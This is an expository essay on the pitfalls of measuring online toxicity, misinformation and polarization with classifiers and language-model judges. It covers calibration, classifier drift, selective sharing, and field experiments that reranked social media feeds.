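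The adjusted mean still doesn't reflect the loss of contact, so the platform would have to publish the number of replies between camps beside it. If that number fell to zero, the platform could not calculate an average for those replies or the adjusted mean, and the missing figure would be hard to overlook.

This approach requires the platform to know or guess which political camp each user belongs to, and many users would object to a company keeping a file on their politics. Outside researchers may not get the data they need to check the result, as the teams that Twitter invited found. Reply links also leave out people who read but don't reply, and the simple additive model of exposure could estimate only their average dislike.

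Post scores and their averages can still be informative. If half of the replies on a forum cross between camps both before and after a change, a fall in the mean toxicity score from 0.25 to 0.13 shows that replies within camps, between camps, or both have become less toxic on average. But it is a mistake to treat an average that ignores who wrote to whom as a measure of how well the camps get along.

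## How classifier errors distort rates and trends

Classifier errors can distort even a simple figure such as the share of comments that are toxic. Collecting more comments does not solve this, because the same kinds of errors recur in every batch. Even if a classifier made no errors, an average of its scores would still ignore who wrote to whom.

### How a doubling can look like a small rise

A toxicity classifier's sensitivity is the share of toxic comments that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable comments that it does not flag. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 200 of the 10,000 comments on a forum are toxic. The classifier flags 160 of the toxic comments and 490 (5%) of the 9,800 acceptable ones. The measured rate is therefore 650 in 10,000, or 6.5%, although the true rate is 2%.

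If the true rate doubles to 4%, the classifier flags 320 toxic comments and 480 acceptable ones, and the measured rate is 8.0%. The doubling looks like a rise of about a quarter. The general formula is

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With this classifier, each extra percentage point of toxic comments raises the measured rate by only 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 points, while the rate of false alarms stays nearly constant. At a true rate of 20%, the false alarms and missed comments cancel out, so the measured rate is correct. Above 20%, the measured rate is too low.

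False alarms matter most when violating posts are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. When the true share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means that about half of the measured violations are false alarms. Errors therefore tend to push the estimate up. If the estimate jumps, the team relabels the same posts and has experts check the most influential ones before accepting the rise as real.

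### False differences between groups

Error rates can also differ between groups. Suppose two forums both have a true toxicity rate of 4%, and the classifier's sensitivity is 80% on both. Its specificity is 95% on the first but 90% on the second, whose members use slang that resembles abuse. The measured rates are 8.0% and 12.8%, so the second forum looks 60% more toxic. This difference can also create a false trend. If the second forum's share of all comments grows from 10% to 50%, the combined measured rate rises from 8.5% to 10.4%, although the true rate is still 4%.

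Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs, and rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. An abusive word in Hindi scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A comparison of toxicity in India and Britain could therefore depend heavily on which languages people used. Jigsaw itself published an early example, the sentence "I am a gay man", which scored as toxic. Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data, so outsiders can measure these differences but cannot trace their causes.

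### Calibration and extrapolation

Analysts can use the scores directly instead of applying a threshold, but they first have to find out what the scores mean. If a classifier is calibrated, each score matches the share of comments with that score that are toxic, so 80% of the comments that score 0.8 are toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores to a dataset that was half toxic and half not.

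On such a dataset, toxic comments might outnumber acceptable ones by four to one among those scoring 0.8. But on a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, acceptable comments are 19 times as common as toxic ones. If each kind of comment gets the same spread of scores as before, the ratio of toxic to acceptable comments at 0.8 becomes 4 to 19, so only about 17% of the comments with that score are toxic. Adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities would greatly overestimate the number of toxic comments on the forum.

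Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, estimate rates in two steps. The first is to calibrate the classifier on a sample that people have labeled. They took comments on news stories from August 2021 and chose about 1,150 each from Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube, sampling some score ranges more heavily than others. Five crowdworkers judged each comment, and the majority decided whether it was toxic.

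Wu and Resnick then fitted a calibration curve for each platform, which gives the probability that a comment with a given score is toxic. On all three platforms, fewer than half of the comments with a Perspective score of 0.5 were toxic. The curves differed, and a YouTube comment with that score was more likely to be toxic than one from the other platforms.

The second step is to extrapolate to later weeks that have no labelled comments. This requires an assumption about what has stayed the same. One option is to assume that the calibration curve is stable, so a comment that scores 0.8 is as likely to be toxic as before. Another is to assume that the class-conditional densities are stable, so toxic comments get the same spread of scores as before, as do acceptable ones, but the proportion of toxic comments may have changed.

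To see why the choice matters, suppose the classifier with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity scores each comment either high or low. In the first month, 200 of 1,000 comments are toxic. It gives high scores to 160 of these and to 40 acceptable comments, so 80% of the high-scoring comments are toxic. Of the 800 low-scoring comments, 40 (5%) are toxic. A year later, the share of comments scoring high has risen from 20% to 30%.

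- With a stable calibration curve, the new rate is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5% = 27.5%.
- With stable class-conditional densities, 0.8 × rate + 0.05 × (1 − rate) must equal 0.3, so the new rate is 33.3%.

The toxicity rate was 20% in the first month, so it has risen by 7.5 points if the curve is stable and by 13.3 points if the densities are stable. The stable-curve assumption damps changes in the scores. In this example, it keeps the estimate between 5% and 80%, even if every comment scores low or every comment scores high. The stable-densities assumption amplifies changes and can push the estimate to 0 or 100%.

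Wu and Resnick tested both methods on simulated data in which they knew the true rates.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True rate, before and after | Estimate with a stable curve | Estimate with stable densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | Strong | 20% → 60% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Densities | Weak | 20% → 60% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Curve | Strong | 23.1% → 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Curve | Weak | 31.2% → 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

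With a weak classifier, the wrong assumption can hide a tripling of the toxicity rate or make a two-point rise look like near-total toxicity. The choice of assumption matters much less when the classifier is strong.

The better assumption depends on how the labels come about. If a buyer decides to recommend a product and then writes a review, the opinion produces the words, which suggests stable densities. If readers read a comment and then decide whether it is toxic, the words produce the label, which suggests a stable curve. Wu and Resnick think this second case describes many social media settings. The curve can still change, however. Crude jokes and veiled threats might both score 0.5, and if threats become more common, a comment with that score becomes more likely to be toxic.

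### The false drop of May 2022

Wu and Resnick applied their method to comments on news stories throughout 2022. For each story they took equal numbers of comments from the three platforms, so that a platform would not look worse just because its users preferred angrier topics. They estimated that 12.93% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. Raw Perspective scores gave much higher figures for all three.

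In May 2022 Perspective began to return much lower scores for many comments. Estimates from raw scores fell sharply, as did those that assumed stable class-conditional densities. The drop might have been mistaken for a sudden improvement in public discourse. Wu and Resnick also fitted calibration curves for the new version, using the comments that people had labelled in 2021. With these curves, the estimates rose slightly on Reddit and YouTube and fell slightly on Twitter/X. It is unlikely that behaviour on the platforms changed lastingly in the same weeks as the software, so a stable calibration curve was probably the better assumption.

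Even the ranking of the platforms was partly uncertain. Toward the end of 2022, Twitter/X was less toxic than Reddit if the densities were stable, but more toxic if the curve was stable. This uncertainty was much larger than the sampling error, so more comments would not have settled the ranking.

### Rescoring the same texts

Language-model developers had the same problem with Perspective. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text fragments for testing whether models produce toxic language. The prompts had not changed, but about 10,000 that had counted as toxic in 2020 no longer did in 2023, while 232 moved the other way. The number counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper reports 49% and Hartmann and colleagues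 repeat that figure.

The retraining also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had stored toxicity scores for the output of 37 language models as it added each model, so the scores came from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output at once, 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its text had not changed. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a new model is added to the benchmark. If those scores change, all the earlier results need rescoring too.

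Jigsaw may have had good reasons to retrain the model, since slurs and coded language change. But it did not announce every update or let researchers keep using an old version. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements.

Hartmann and colleagues make the more basic objection that Perspective was often the wrong tool for the question. Because it scores each text without its context, it can confuse an attack with a reply that condemns one. They cite Gervais and colleagues, who compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of incivility. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines the share of uncivil tweets that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and it would be 0.33 if both shares were about a third.

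Inaccurate classifiers can still detect trends. Stanford HAI describes a study that applied a classifier to all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and found that incivility had risen. If a classifier's error rates stay constant, they shrink a trend but don't reverse it, as long as the classifier flags uncivil tweets more often than civil ones. Over more than a decade, though, politicians may adopt new insults or quote their opponents' insults more often, which may change the error rates. To rule this out, researchers would have to check samples from different years by hand.

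### What language-model judges repair

Language models can fix some of these faults. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate politicians' tweets from 0 to 3, with written definitions and a published prompt. The model was instructed to rate the politician's own stance when a tweet quotes an insult to condemn it. Researchers can also keep a copy of an open-weight model, so that it doesn't change without their knowledge. They don't always choose the most accurate model, however. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* used a small Gemma model although GPT-4.1-nano had performed better, mainly because OpenAI's service cost nearly ten times as much.

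But language models can also create false trends. Yue compared language-model labels with those of crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those with no form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

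This matters because people say "you" more often as a conversation goes on. Among comments that raters found non-toxic, a second-person word appeared in 23% of thread openers and 61% of comments six or more replies down. The toxicity rate rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply when Haiku judged the comments, but fell by 0.12 points by the raters' labels. Changing "you" to the third person removed about two thirds of the false rise. A forum whose members began to have longer exchanges could therefore get a higher toxicity rate from Haiku even if they stayed polite.

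Showing Haiku the comment being answered made its false rise larger. A judge's overall agreement with people doesn't reveal a false trend, because it measures how many errors the judge makes, not where they occur. In a smaller sample, Yue adjusted the judges to flag the same share of comments as the crowd did. Haiku then agreed with the crowd somewhat better than a Gemma model did, but it still showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma and the crowd both showed it falling.

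The choice of model and prompt affects results in other fields too. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even with the best models they tried, the conclusion was wrong for about 31% of the hypotheses. Missed effects were more common than false ones. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompts, a dishonest researcher could have found a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. Newer models may do better, but Yue's results come from a recent model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

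### How far correction can go

Supporters of item scores can reply that known errors are correctable. If an analyst knows a classifier's sensitivity and specificity, the formula for the measured rate also works in reverse. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the result, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

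For the forum at the start, this correction turns 6.5% into 0.015/0.75 = 2% and 8.0% into 0.03/0.75 = 4%, so the doubling is visible again. Corrections can be large in practice. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 British police logs. The model flagged evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of the logs. After people reviewed a sample of its labels, the corrected estimate was 5.0%, with a margin of error from 3.7% to 6.5%.

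The correction is accurate only if the estimated error rates are accurate. If the forum analyst estimates specificity at 94% when it is actually 95%, the corrected rates are 0.7% and 2.7%, and the doubling looks like a quadrupling. With an estimate of 93%, the first rate is negative. Errors like these matter more when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, because the formula divides by it.

Correcting several groups' rates with the same pair of error rates can make comparisons between them less accurate. For example, the two forums with true rates of 4% have measured rates of 8.0% and 12.8%. If the analyst uses the first forum's specificity to correct both, the rates become 4% and 10.4%, and the false gap grows from 4.8 to 6.4 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing error rates can even reverse a comparison. In his test, a language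 model graded two other models' answers to biology questions, and it was much better at grading one of them. With shared error rates, the corrected results could rank the wrong model higher with high statistical confidence.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that, under an assumption about the judge that it calls mild and realistic, a correction can remain unbiased even when the new texts differ from the calibration texts. Yue's results show why such assumptions need checking. Haiku's errors depended on a comment's place in the conversation, so correcting with overall error rates more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points per level.

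The safer remedy is to keep collecting human labels from the data being studied. Yue's method, Threadsafe, uses the language model's scores to choose which comments people label, then uses those labels to correct the model's predictions. Because the method records how likely each comment was to be chosen, its estimate of how toxicity changes with depth is unbiased even if the model's errors follow a pattern. In simulated audits, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the false rise in toxicity suggested by Haiku's scores. Pinterest similarly has people check a random part of each day's sample.

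Labels are expensive, and Baumann and colleagues found that standard corrections reduced false discoveries to the intended level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Sometimes it is simpler not to use a classifier. Wu and Resnick advise anyone who needs just one rate, for a fairly common kind of comment, to have people label a random sample and report the share they find.

Even a perfect correction recovers only the rate that human raters would have given. For one set of replies that Yue cites, raters who saw each reply alone called 7.2% toxic, while a second group who also saw the comment being answered called only 1.2% toxic. Someone has to decide which rate matters before an analyst can estimate it.

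A correct overall rate also does not show who is being rude to whom. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) ask whether toxic political posts on X during the 2024 US election reflected how partisans talked among themselves or how they attacked the other side. Answering this requires separate rates for replies to the same side and replies to the other side, and a classifier that gives too much weight to the word "you" may have different error rates for each. The calibration sample would therefore need enough replies of each kind to estimate both error rates.

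## Accurate items and misinformed populations

Even if every label were correct, the people who read the texts might still not know the same things. In a town whose mayor is seeking re-election, her supporters might read ten true stories about her successes, such as the bridge she repaired and the clinic she opened, while her opponents read ten true stories about her failures, such as late accounts and a contract that went to her cousin. Each group's reading would be 100% accurate, just as it would be if both groups had read the same ten stories.

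A simple measure of overlap is the number of stories both groups have read, divided by the number that at least one group has read. It is 10/10 = 1 if they share all ten stories and 0/20 = 0 if they share none. With no overlap, each side argues from facts that the other has never heard and may suspect it of inventing. Each side is also likely to misjudge the mayor, although neither has read anything false.

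### True headlines and vaccine intentions

In a study published in *Science* in May 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much Facebook links, including true but one-sided stories, affected Americans' willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. They defined a link's impact as its persuasive effect on those who see it, combined with its exposure. They estimated persuasive effects using two survey experiments with 18,725 participants in all, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*.

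In the first experiment, 8,603 people saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Before and after, they said how willing they were to be vaccinated. A single piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average, but some pieces had much larger effects than others.

The second experiment tested 90 widely shared vaccine stories on 10,122 people. Other participants rated how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which party it favoured, and whether it suggested the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the harm rating consistently predicted a headline's effect on vaccination intentions. False headlines tended to lower intentions more, but falsity no longer had a significant effect once the researchers accounted for how harmful a headline made the vaccine seem.

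The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effects of 13,206 vaccine-related links that were popular in the first three months of 2021. They combined each prediction with Facebook's data on how many users had viewed the link, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

The links drew 2.7 billion views, about 12 for each of Facebook's 233 million US users. Those that fact-checkers had flagged drew only 8.7 million, about one for every 27 users. Flagged links were more persuasive per view, but *Study*, a report from the infectious-disease research centre CIDRAP, gives their total effect as −0.05 percentage points per user. The total effect of unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine was −2.28 points, about 46 times as large.

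A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure for the flagged links. If each of their 8.7 million views lowered one person's intention by 1.5 points, the average drop over all 233 million users would be 1.5 × 8.7/233 = 0.056 points.

The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. It had 54.9 million views, so it needed to lower vaccination intentions by only 0.24 points per view to match the combined effect of all the flagged links. The article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened the article. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) gives an example from politics. The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 election reported that military ballots, mostly for Donald Trump, had turned up in the rubbish. This was true, but the headline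 didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

### How firm the vaccine estimate is

The comparison between flagged and unflagged links is more reliable than the estimated size of either effect. Iyer (2024) points out in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* that the effects per view are predictions from a model, and that the researchers had tested only 130 headlines. But even if the model overstated the effect of the unflagged links tenfold, their total effect would be more than four times that of the flagged ones.

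The researchers measured whether people said they intended to get vaccinated, not whether they did. In an exploratory calculation, the researchers estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the vaccine-sceptical content. The estimated fall in intentions corresponds to about 5.3 million people, so the lower figure presumably allows for people who would not have acted on their intentions. A change in intention is also not the same as a false belief, because two people can know the exact risks of a vaccine and still make different choices.

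VaccineNation describes the total as a lower bound because the data left out videos, photos and posts without links. But the method could also make the total too high. Like the simple model of exposure, the method assumes that effects add up, even for someone who sees many similar headlines. Survey participants also probably paid more attention to headlines than people scrolling through Facebook do. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, describes the results of other experiments as mixed and the average effect of misinformation on intentions as small.

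The 2.28-point figure also leaves out stories that encouraged people to get vaccinated, so it isn't the net effect of vaccine news on Facebook. Facebook showed links to fewer people once fact-checkers had flagged them, which may partly explain why flagged links had so few views. Their small effect therefore doesn't prove that flagging was pointless.

### Misleading people with genuine results

The tobacco industry also used true findings to mislead. In 1954 its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to the industry. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) call this tactic selective sharing. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, they built a model to test how well it can work when every result is genuine.

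Scientists in the model compare an old treatment that cures 50% of patients with a new one whose cure rate they don't know, as in the earlier example of doctors who gave up on a better treatment. Policy makers run no studies. They begin by doubting the new treatment and revise their beliefs when they hear results from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result but passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse than the old one.

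In one round, the new treatment might cure 60% of patients, while a policy maker thinks there is only a 25% chance of this and a 75% chance that it cures 40%. The policy maker's odds in favour of 60% are therefore 1 to 3. A recovery is 1.5 times as likely at a cure rate of 60% as at 40%, so each recovery multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

Ten scientists each try the new treatment on five patients. The numbers who recover are 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, or 30 of the 50 patients. The propagandist passes on the last three results. The policy maker's new belief depends on which studies they hear about:

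| Results the policy maker hears | Recoveries | Failures | Belief that the new treatment is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten studies | 30 | 20 | 95% |
| Two studies with 3 recoveries each | 6 | 4 | 43% |
| The same two, plus the propagandist's three | 11 | 14 | 9% |
| All ten, plus the propagandist's three again | 35 | 30 | 72% |

A policy maker who listens to two scientists becomes more wrong after also hearing from the propagandist, although every result is accurate. Listening to all ten scientists protects a policy maker well, even one who counts the three poor results twice. Weatherall and colleagues also ran a version without double counting, in which the propagandist was less effective but the overall pattern was similar.

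Over many rounds, the scientists in the simulations could settle on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. Larger studies made this less likely. If one scientist had treated all 50 patients, the chance of fewer than half recovering would have been about 6%, compared with 32% in a study of five patients. Adding scientists didn't always help. Policy makers who kept listening to the same few scientists received no more results from them, while the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from.

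A journalist who doesn't intend to mislead can also slow learning. In another version, policy makers got all their information from a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. They still moved toward the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist chose two results at random.

These policy makers are unusually trusting, because they treat the propagandist's results as a fair sample. A more suspicious person would wonder why every study from the same source reached the same conclusion. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that people could account for such filtering, but leave the questions of how to do so and when it would help to future work.

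### Labels that cover more than truth

Supporters of item scores could replace the true-or-false label with a better measure, such as a rating of how misleading an item is. *RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence and context support. This definition covers omission and selective presentation, so the ballot headline could count as misleading even though it was true. The vaccine study used a rating of this kind, which measured how harmful a headline made the vaccine seem. Researchers can combine such a rating with view counts to estimate much of the effect on average intentions that a true-or-false label misses.

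The results in the tobacco model are harder to label. "One of five patients recovered" is a fair report of a small study and would be useful in a complete review. It misleads only when someone sends it without the more favorable results, so a rater would have to know what else the reader has seen.

Information about who shares a story can help identify mainstream articles that contain narratives found in misinformation. Goel, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, looked for articles from reliable outlets that were shared by people who also shared fake news. These articles were more likely than others from the same outlets to contain such narratives. Each article has its own co-sharing score, but computing it requires data on the behaviour of many users.

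Even with a good score, a platform has to decide what to do about a true story. Removing the report of the doctor's death would suppress legitimate news. Allen favours crowdsourced fact-checking, and MIT Sloan mentions Community Notes as an example. A note saying there were only nine ballots would leave the story up and supply the missing fact, if raters with different views approved it in time.

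### Two audiences with different facts

In an experiment in 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks, as they explained to Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. The median participant was asked to watch seven hours a week. Participants averaged 12.4 correct answers out of 15 on quizzes about the programmes, which suggests that most of them did watch. A control group was not paid to watch CNN.

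The paid viewers were less likely than the control group to believe that Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against COVID-19 at its rallies. They were also less likely to agree that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots. Their rating of Trump on a feeling thermometer fell by 3 points, but there was no detectable effect on how they voted.

Broockman and Kalla attribute part of this to partisan coverage filtering, in which a network reports mainly the facts that suit its side. CNN also filtered its coverage. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Kalla said Fox covered the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and Arab states, about fifteen times as much as CNN. The paid viewers also became more doubtful that Fox would discuss something bad Trump had done. This suggests that people, unlike the policy makers in the tobacco model, can learn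 to notice filtering when they see what their usual source leaves out.

The experiment didn't isolate the effect of selecting true facts, because CNN also differed from Fox in its commentary and in the claims it treated as credible. But it measured people's beliefs, which can't be determined from the broadcasts alone.

### Measuring facts in common

Persuasion scores and view counts cannot show whether two groups have seen the same facts. In a town with 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing readers, 20 true stories might each reach 50 people from each side. Or ten might reach everyone on the left and the other ten everyone on the right. Every story gets 100 views in both cases, so the exposure-weighted total is the same, even though the two sides have no stories in common in the second case.

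Some recent studies measure overlap in sources or topics, which are easier to record than facts. *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026) scores Twitter users on how much ideologically distant media they consume. Users in the left-side and extreme groups mostly scored low, while those in the centre and slightly to the right more often scored high. But sources are only a rough guide to facts, because two newspapers with opposite politics may report the same unemployment figure.

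Comparing the facts that two outlets report requires articles about the same event. *You're Not Gonna Believe This* (2025), an analysis of partisan news, pairs similar articles from Fox and CNN. One pair in its high-similarity group matches a Fox story about a Supreme Court ruling on deportations with a CNN story about a ruling on dismissed federal employees. These two articles would have few facts in common even if both outlets reported fairly.

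*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured overlap between readers directly, though in topics rather than facts. In an experiment with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post's website, some saw AI-written answers above the usual search results. The researchers defined shared information as the quarter of topics that reached the most readers in the control group. Readers who saw AI answers consumed 69% more shared information, and the topics they read were more similar from one reader to another than in the control group.

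This result depends on how overlap is measured. Total consumption rose by 82%, so shared topics made up a slightly smaller part of what readers consumed. The measure also counts an answer as consumed when it appears on the screen. If only opened articles count, shared topics reached 35.1% of readers with AI answers and 36.9% of readers without them. The experiment did not compare political groups, so any increase in overlap could have occurred mainly among readers who already agreed.

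People who read the same articles may not learn the same facts. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that shared sources can widen differences in knowledge because better-informed audiences are more likely to work out the truth for certain. Less-informed audiences may still reduce their uncertainty more, so whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on how one measures knowledge.

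A survey could measure shared facts more directly by asking both groups the same questions. If everyone in each group answers five of ten questions correctly, the average score is 50% whether the groups know the same five facts or different ones. Researchers therefore have to compare answers question by question, which would also measure the "shared reality" that Cortico proposed to track. They must also choose the questions carefully, because ten questions about the mayor's bridge and clinic would make her supporters look well informed and her opponents ignorant, while ten about the accounts and her cousin's contract would do the reverse.

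## Field experiments that changed what people see

Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN changed some of their beliefs, but a platform can usually change only its ranking, by moving posts up or down the feed, adding them or leaving them out. Several research teams have tested whether such changes make people less hostile to the other party. They altered the feeds of randomly chosen users on real platforms and compared those users with a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

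### Ten days on X

Piccardi and colleagues ran the most direct test of ranking by item score, published in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They recruited American Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. A browser extension left every feed unchanged for the first three days, then reordered the treatment groups' feeds for the remaining seven.

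The team ran two experiments at once, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 participants, the extension pushed posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity far down the feed. In the other, with 529 participants, it added more of these posts. Afterwards, people who saw fewer such posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (margin of error 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did (0.17 to 4.79).

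Each margin comes close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because opposite treatments had opposite effects. In addition, 74% of participants said they had noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were unlikely to have adjusted their answers to suit the study.

Short surveys inside the feed also showed an effect on mood. On a 100-point scale, anger fell by about 5 points and sadness by about 4 when people saw fewer of the posts, and both rose by similar amounts when people saw more. These effects had disappeared by the final survey. The difference in warmth remained, but that survey came only a day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the difference lasted.

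The participants also saw more political content than most users. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. The experiment would have pushed down few posts for someone who uses X to follow football.

### Six months on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer experiment, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their browser extension altered the desktop Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of most of the 9,386 participants. The others kept their usual feeds and served as a control group. Three of the five ranking methods came from a public competition. The team chose the other two, which used Perspective's scores and had some funding from Jigsaw.

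The table shows each method's effect on affective polarization and on how people described their experience of the platforms. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ, and an asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Method | What the extension did | Polarization | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that scored well on qualities such as compassion and curiosity | −0.015 | −0.025 |
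| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down those that scored high on qualities such as insult and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a well-known liberal doubting immigration | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
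| Add News | Added news from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The polarization index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. The pooled fall of 0.027 standard deviations is very small. If scores follow a bell curve, it would move someone from the middle of the control group past about 1% of the group.

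The gap between thermometer ratings of the two parties was about 40 degrees, and the treatments narrowed it by 1.5. Stray and colleagues compare this with two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization. But the thermometer result alone was not significant at the 5% level, because its margin of error runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1.

They also call it similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that study measured only warmth toward the other party. The 1.5 degrees in the longer experiment also includes feelings toward people's own party, which seemed to cool about as much as feelings toward the other party warmed. If half of the 1.5 degrees came from each change, warmth toward the other party rose by about 0.7 degrees, a third of the earlier effect.

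All five methods pointed toward less polarization. This is somewhat weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be, because every method shared one control group. If that group happened to become unusually hostile, all five methods would appear to reduce polarization.

The results only partly support scoring posts by their text. Moving constructive posts up had a significant effect only when toxic posts were also moved down, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Add News, which chose posts mainly by their source and topic, did as well as either. Diverse Approval, which most resembles the bridging scores of Community Notes, had the smallest estimated effect. The team had not systematically validated the model that predicted each party's approval, so this was a poor test of ranking posts by real approval from both parties.

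### Side effects and missing answers

General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. Even Add News, designed to improve knowledge, didn't help people tell real headlines from altered ones. Each survey used only five headlines, though, so people could have learned a good deal that it missed.

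Participants reported a slightly worse experience of the platforms. The questions covered whether they had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and news can be depressing even when it makes the other party seem more reasonable.

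The changes in use were small. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The team does not know why X was different.

Many participants dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and entered the final sample. The survey before the election drew 5,700 responses, and the one before the inauguration drew 3,739. Someone who answered only the first survey has no measured change in attitude. By the team's count, 53% of the final sample completed at least one later survey, so the attitude results rest on about 5,000 people. (The 5,700 responses presumably include some from people outside the final sample.)

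Dropout can bias a result even when equal numbers leave each group. Suppose the new feeds annoy the angriest partisans, who quit, while the people who quit the control group are mostly bored moderates. The remaining treated people might then end up friendlier than the remaining controls even if the feeds changed no one's attitudes. To check for this, Stray and colleagues predicted who would answer from characteristics such as party, income and initial polarization. The predictions worked equally well in both groups, which makes this bias less likely but can't rule out unmeasured differences.

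Testing many outcomes also raises the risk of a chance finding. The team announced ten main outcomes in advance, and if the treatments did nothing, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. The fall in polarization is probably not just chance, because it fits with the result on X. But among people who had not been using X, the fall was smaller, at 0.015 standard deviations, and was not significant. There was only about half as much data for that group, so it is hard to tell whether the treatment worked less well for them.

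### Experiments that found no change in hostility

During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Other experiments in the same project removed reshared posts or, as *Opinion dynamics* describes, showed people less from sources that shared their politics. People saw different posts, but the researchers detected no change in polarization.

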